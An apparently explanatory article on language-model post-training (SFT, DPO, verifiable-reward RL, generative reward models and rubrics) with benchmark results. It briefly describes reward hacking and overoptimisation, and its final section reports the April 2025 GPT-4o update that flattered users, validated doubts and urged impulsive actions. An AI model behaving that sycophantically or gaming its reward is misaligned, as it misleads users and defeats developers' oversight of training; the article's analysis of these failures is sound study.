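A third of the Think version's SFT examples are mathematics problems that appear up to 16 times each, with a different solution every time. This should reduce the penalty that SFT places on good alternatives, but one model wrote those solutions, and Karouzos and colleagues found that the Think version still lost most of its variety during SFT.

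*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, by SFT followed by reinforcement learning. A single student model then learns from all the experts through on-policy distillation. The student writes an answer, and training reduces the KL divergence from the student to the expert. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the expert 0.05, that token contributes $\log(0.5/0.05)$, or 2.3, to the loss. The student therefore gets a signal for every token, as in SFT, but on text it wrote itself. This step resembles DAgger, in which an expert corrects the learner's own actions, and it needs neither a stored answer nor a comparison.

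### Results with a stage missing

Ettinger and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Think model with and without its later training stages. The average covers ten benchmarks, and the other columns show three of them.

| Stages | Average | Precise instructions (IFEval) | Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 77.9 | 57.6 | 67.8 |
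| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 75.9 | 62.7 | 75.1 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 82.8 | 62.4 | 70.7 |
| All three | 74.1 | 82.3 | 64.2 | 73.4 |

Leaving out DPO lowers scores by 2.2 points on average, and leaving out reinforcement learning lowers them by 1.4. These figures come from a single run, and scores on the noisiest benchmarks typically vary by about a point when the team repeats an evaluation. The table has no version without SFT.

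In Tülu 3, nearly all the improvement after SFT came from DPO. The 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 60.6 to 64.7 with DPO, then to 65.1 with reinforcement learning. The 70-billion-parameter model's average rose from 72.6 to 76.2 with DPO and stayed at 76.2 after reinforcement learning. DPO also raised the smaller model's AlpacaEval win rate from 12.4% to 33.5%, but that model's safety score fell from 93.1 to 87.2. A language model made the comparisons for DPO and another judges AlpacaEval, so some of the gain in win rate may reflect biases the two models share.

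Preference training does not always help. In early tests by Lambert and colleagues on one public dataset, an SFT model averaged 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered the average to 55.2, and PPO with a reward model reached 55.5 at best. Only a version of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length beat the SFT model, at 57.3. In a later test, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took 28 hours on two machines, compared with 4 hours on one for DPO. Lambert and colleagues had trained the reward model only once and had not tuned it. They chose DPO largely because it needed less compute, so their choice is weak evidence about how good RLHF could be.

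The Olmo 3 experiment most relevant to the dispute over supervised data starts from an SFT model with an average score of 70.3. Ettinger and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a much stronger model, answer a new set of prompts. Further SFT on those answers lowered the average to 64.5. They then paired each answer with one from a very weak model, Qwen3-0.6B, and trained the original SFT model with DPO to prefer the stronger model's answer, which raised its average from 70.3 to 72.9.

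This control, which Raghavendra and colleagues' comparison of SFT and DPO lacked, shows that the gain came from contrasting the preferred answers with bad ones, not from the preferred answers alone. The training used no reinforcement learning, and nobody judged the pairs. Ettinger and colleagues assumed that the larger model's answer was better. The result doesn't rule out that better supervised data would also help, since they suspect that the new answers were worse than those the model had already learned from. In another test, an Instruct model scored 3.3 points higher when its SFT began from the Think version's SFT model, so additional supervised training could still help.

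NVIDIA ran a related test for *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025). One model had about three passes of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) followed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Another had about five passes of SFT, until it stopped improving. Reinforcement learning matched or beat the longer SFT in every field tested. The extra passes reused the same data, so the test shows the limit of repeating written answers but doesn't show how much collecting better ones would help.

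Few developers publish tests like these. Ettinger and colleagues write that reinforcement learning runs were too long and expensive for them to test every choice of data and algorithm. According to *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026), most published recipes train on a mixture of datasets and so can't show what any one dataset adds. A developer may also keep a stage because its software already supports it, or because the stage fixes one fault that matters to customers. A stage's continued use in a pipeline is therefore weak evidence that it is necessary.

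The SFT models in these tests also don't show the effects of supervised learning alone. They learned from GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and similar models, which had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Other developers' reward signals therefore partly shaped the SFT models' answers, as they did for earlier models that imitated ChatGPT.

### Comparisons made by language models

For Tülu 3, four models picked at random from a pool answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a random lower-rated answer became the rejected one. Some pairs included an answer from the Tülu SFT model, and these on-policy answers improved the results.

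The choice of judge hardly mattered when Lambert and colleagues trained models on the ratings of five different judges, with average scores ranging only from 56.6 to 57.3. The choice of answers mattered more. When Ettinger and colleagues moved to a newer judge and better answer-writing models, they saw no gain over their older data, and sometimes a loss. They think the answers had all become too good to differ much. The method worked once they included answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one in each pair. They also found that judges favoured long answers, so in chat data they limited the difference in length between paired answers to 100 tokens.

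An AI judge can score responses without a reference answer. People still supply the judging criteria and most of the prompts, and their preferences shaped the judge during its training. Like a human rater who doesn't know the facts, the judge can't reliably mark down a made-up detail such as an invented birthday.

### Reward models that write before they score

A standard reward model outputs a number and gives no reasons. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two answers, usually writes out an assessment, and then names the better one. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, show how to turn such verdicts into a reward. If the judge prefers the policy's answer to a fixed alternative with probability $p$, the Bradley-Terry model puts the difference between their scores at

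$$r = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 24 of 32 sampled verdicts favour the policy's answer, $p$ is 0.75 and the reward is about 1.1. The alternative answer can be a person's demonstration or a sample from the SFT model. A pipeline may therefore still use a stored answer for comparison, but that answer doesn't have to be correct or the only acceptable one.

Mahan and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. Without further training, it agreed with the labels in a large preference dataset 52% of the time when it gave only a verdict, and 68% when it reasoned first. A standard reward model trained on the dataset reached 73 to 74%.

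The team then trained the judge on its own reasoning in two ways. SFT on the reasoning that led to correct verdicts left its accuracy at 67%. DPO, which also used the reasoning that led to wrong verdicts, raised it to 74%. As in the Olmo 3 experiment, the model improved only when training contrasted good examples with bad ones. A language model labelled the dataset, so these figures measure agreement with that model rather than with people. The trained judges did considerably better than standard reward models on unfamiliar kinds of comparison.

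In one example, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. One answer is "Dolphin and shark", and the other names sharks, whales and dolphins. The untrained judge rates the longer list as more comprehensive, while the trained judge chooses the shorter answer because the user asked for two species.

NVIDIA uses a judge of this kind in the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters assesses the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It does this for every pair of the policy's answers to a prompt. A separate adjustment discourages needless length. The data for this stage come partly from Chatbot Arena users' votes, so it still relies in part on human comparisons.

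Having a judge reason in writing before its verdict doesn't prevent overoptimisation. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares policies trained against judges with 4 billion parameters, using Elo ratings from a separate evaluation. With a trained judge that reasoned first, the policy's rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. At the same step, a policy trained with an untrained reasoning judge was rated 542. With a trained judge that gave only its verdict, the peak was 961. The judge that was most accurate on fixed answers was not always the best to train with, which agrees with findings on standard reward models.

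### Scoring an answer with a rubric

A rubric replaces one overall judgement with a list of criteria written for the prompt. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives each criterion $j$ a weight $w_j$ and lets a judge decide whether the answer meets it, so that $c_j$ is 1 or 0. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Suppose a model explains the moon landing to a six-year-old like this: "A big rocket took astronauts to the moon. They met the people who live there. Then they flew home." An invented rubric might score it as follows.

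| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that people travelled to the moon | 3 | Yes | 3 |
| Makes no false statement | 4 | No | 0 |
| Uses words a six-year-old knows | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Has no more than four sentences | 1 | Yes | 1 |

The reward is 6/10, or 0.6. If the answer had the astronauts collecting rocks instead of meeting people, the reward would be 1. An answer about sending back pictures for everyone to see would also score 1, so the two good answers get equal rewards, which often doesn't happen with learned reward models. But a dull answer that meets all four criteria scores 1 too. A developer who wants charm has to add it to the list, and the judge then needs some ability to recognize it.

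The score also depends on the weights. If the criterion about false statements had a weight of 1, the answer with people on the moon would score 6/7, or 0.86, and training would discourage it less.

Rubrics don't require a reference answer, but a person or another language model has to write the criteria. A criterion such as "says that the landing was in 1969" still contains part of a known answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining rubrics for open-ended questions with automatic checks for closed ones did better than using either alone. Graders can also use rubrics to mark down faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result.

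### Rewards that a program can check

*Rubrics as Rewards* treats a verifiable reward as a rubric with a single criterion, which a program checks against the known answer. In Tülu 3, a correct answer earned 10 points and any other answer earned none. About half the prompts were mathematics problems with stored solutions. The rest contained instructions that a short program could check, such as to write exactly three paragraphs.

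For mathematics, this method uses the known correct answer again, but only to grade the model's result, so the model can set out its working in any way. This is Goldberg's 2023 proposal with a program in place of the text-comparison model. For programming, people or models supply tests instead of an answer, and for a rule about paragraphs they supply only the rule.

Olmo 3 uses a version of GRPO, so an answer's weight depends on how its reward compares with the average for that prompt. If all the sampled answers are right or all are wrong, every weight is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed prompts that the 7-billion-parameter Think model answered correctly more than 62.5% of the time.

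About 58% of the Think version's reinforcement prompts were mathematics problems or precise instructions, 22% were programming problems and 20% were general chat. Qwen3-32B scored the chat answers from 0 to 1, using a reference answer where one existed. For one of the chat sources, the team dropped prompts where a model's answers overlapped very little with the reference. This removed noisy and overly hard prompts, but probably also some of the most open-ended ones, where good answers share little wording.

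A correct check can still lead to overoptimisation, because it covers only part of what makes an answer good. In Tülu 3, a weaker KL penalty usually lowered the average score across all benchmarks. Adding a reward model's score to the check made results noisier, so Lambert and colleagues left it out. Ettinger and colleagues dropped the KL penalty and report no harm. But when they trained only on following precise instructions, the model's AlpacaEval win rate fell as its instruction-following score rose. Mixing in other tasks, including chat scored by a language model, prevented this. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) likewise reports that training on all tasks at once was more stable than training on them in turn, and less prone to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly.

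Mixing did not fully preserve the 32-billion-parameter Think model's AlpacaEval win rate in a longer run. When the team extended reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, the model's score on IFBench, a test of unfamiliar precise instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1. Its AlpacaEval win rate had risen from 69.1% after SFT to 78.6% after DPO, but it fell to 74.2% in the original reinforcement learning run and to 69.1% in the longer one, which cancelled the whole gain from preference training.

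Training with verifiable rewards also takes a lot of human work. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* trained an already strong model on one set of expert-built tasks at a time, with no further SFT and no KL penalty. Training on a set of realistic programming tasks raised the model's score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a software engineering test, from 86.9% to 92.1%. The experts built the problems and their marking schemes.

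### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, within days of its release because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models by supervised fine-tuning on good answers from people or existing models, followed by reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main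 reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

This can happen without any signal being faulty. In an invented example, the main signal scores an honest criticism of a business plan at 1.0 and a flattering answer at 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score them at 0.2 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.84 to 0.66. At 50%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.60. OpenAI published neither its weights nor a test that removed one change at a time, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

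A thumbs-up is human feedback, but it differs from a ranking by a trained labeller. The user sees a single answer, has no instructions about what to reward, and responds before finding out whether the advice was good. OpenAI said in its first statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on its developer forum.

OpenAI's usual tests looked good, but none of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. A small number of users seemed to like the new model in a trial, but the trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up data that training had just rewarded. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model.

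The rollout ran from 24 to 25 April. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The company said it would add tests for sycophancy and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good.
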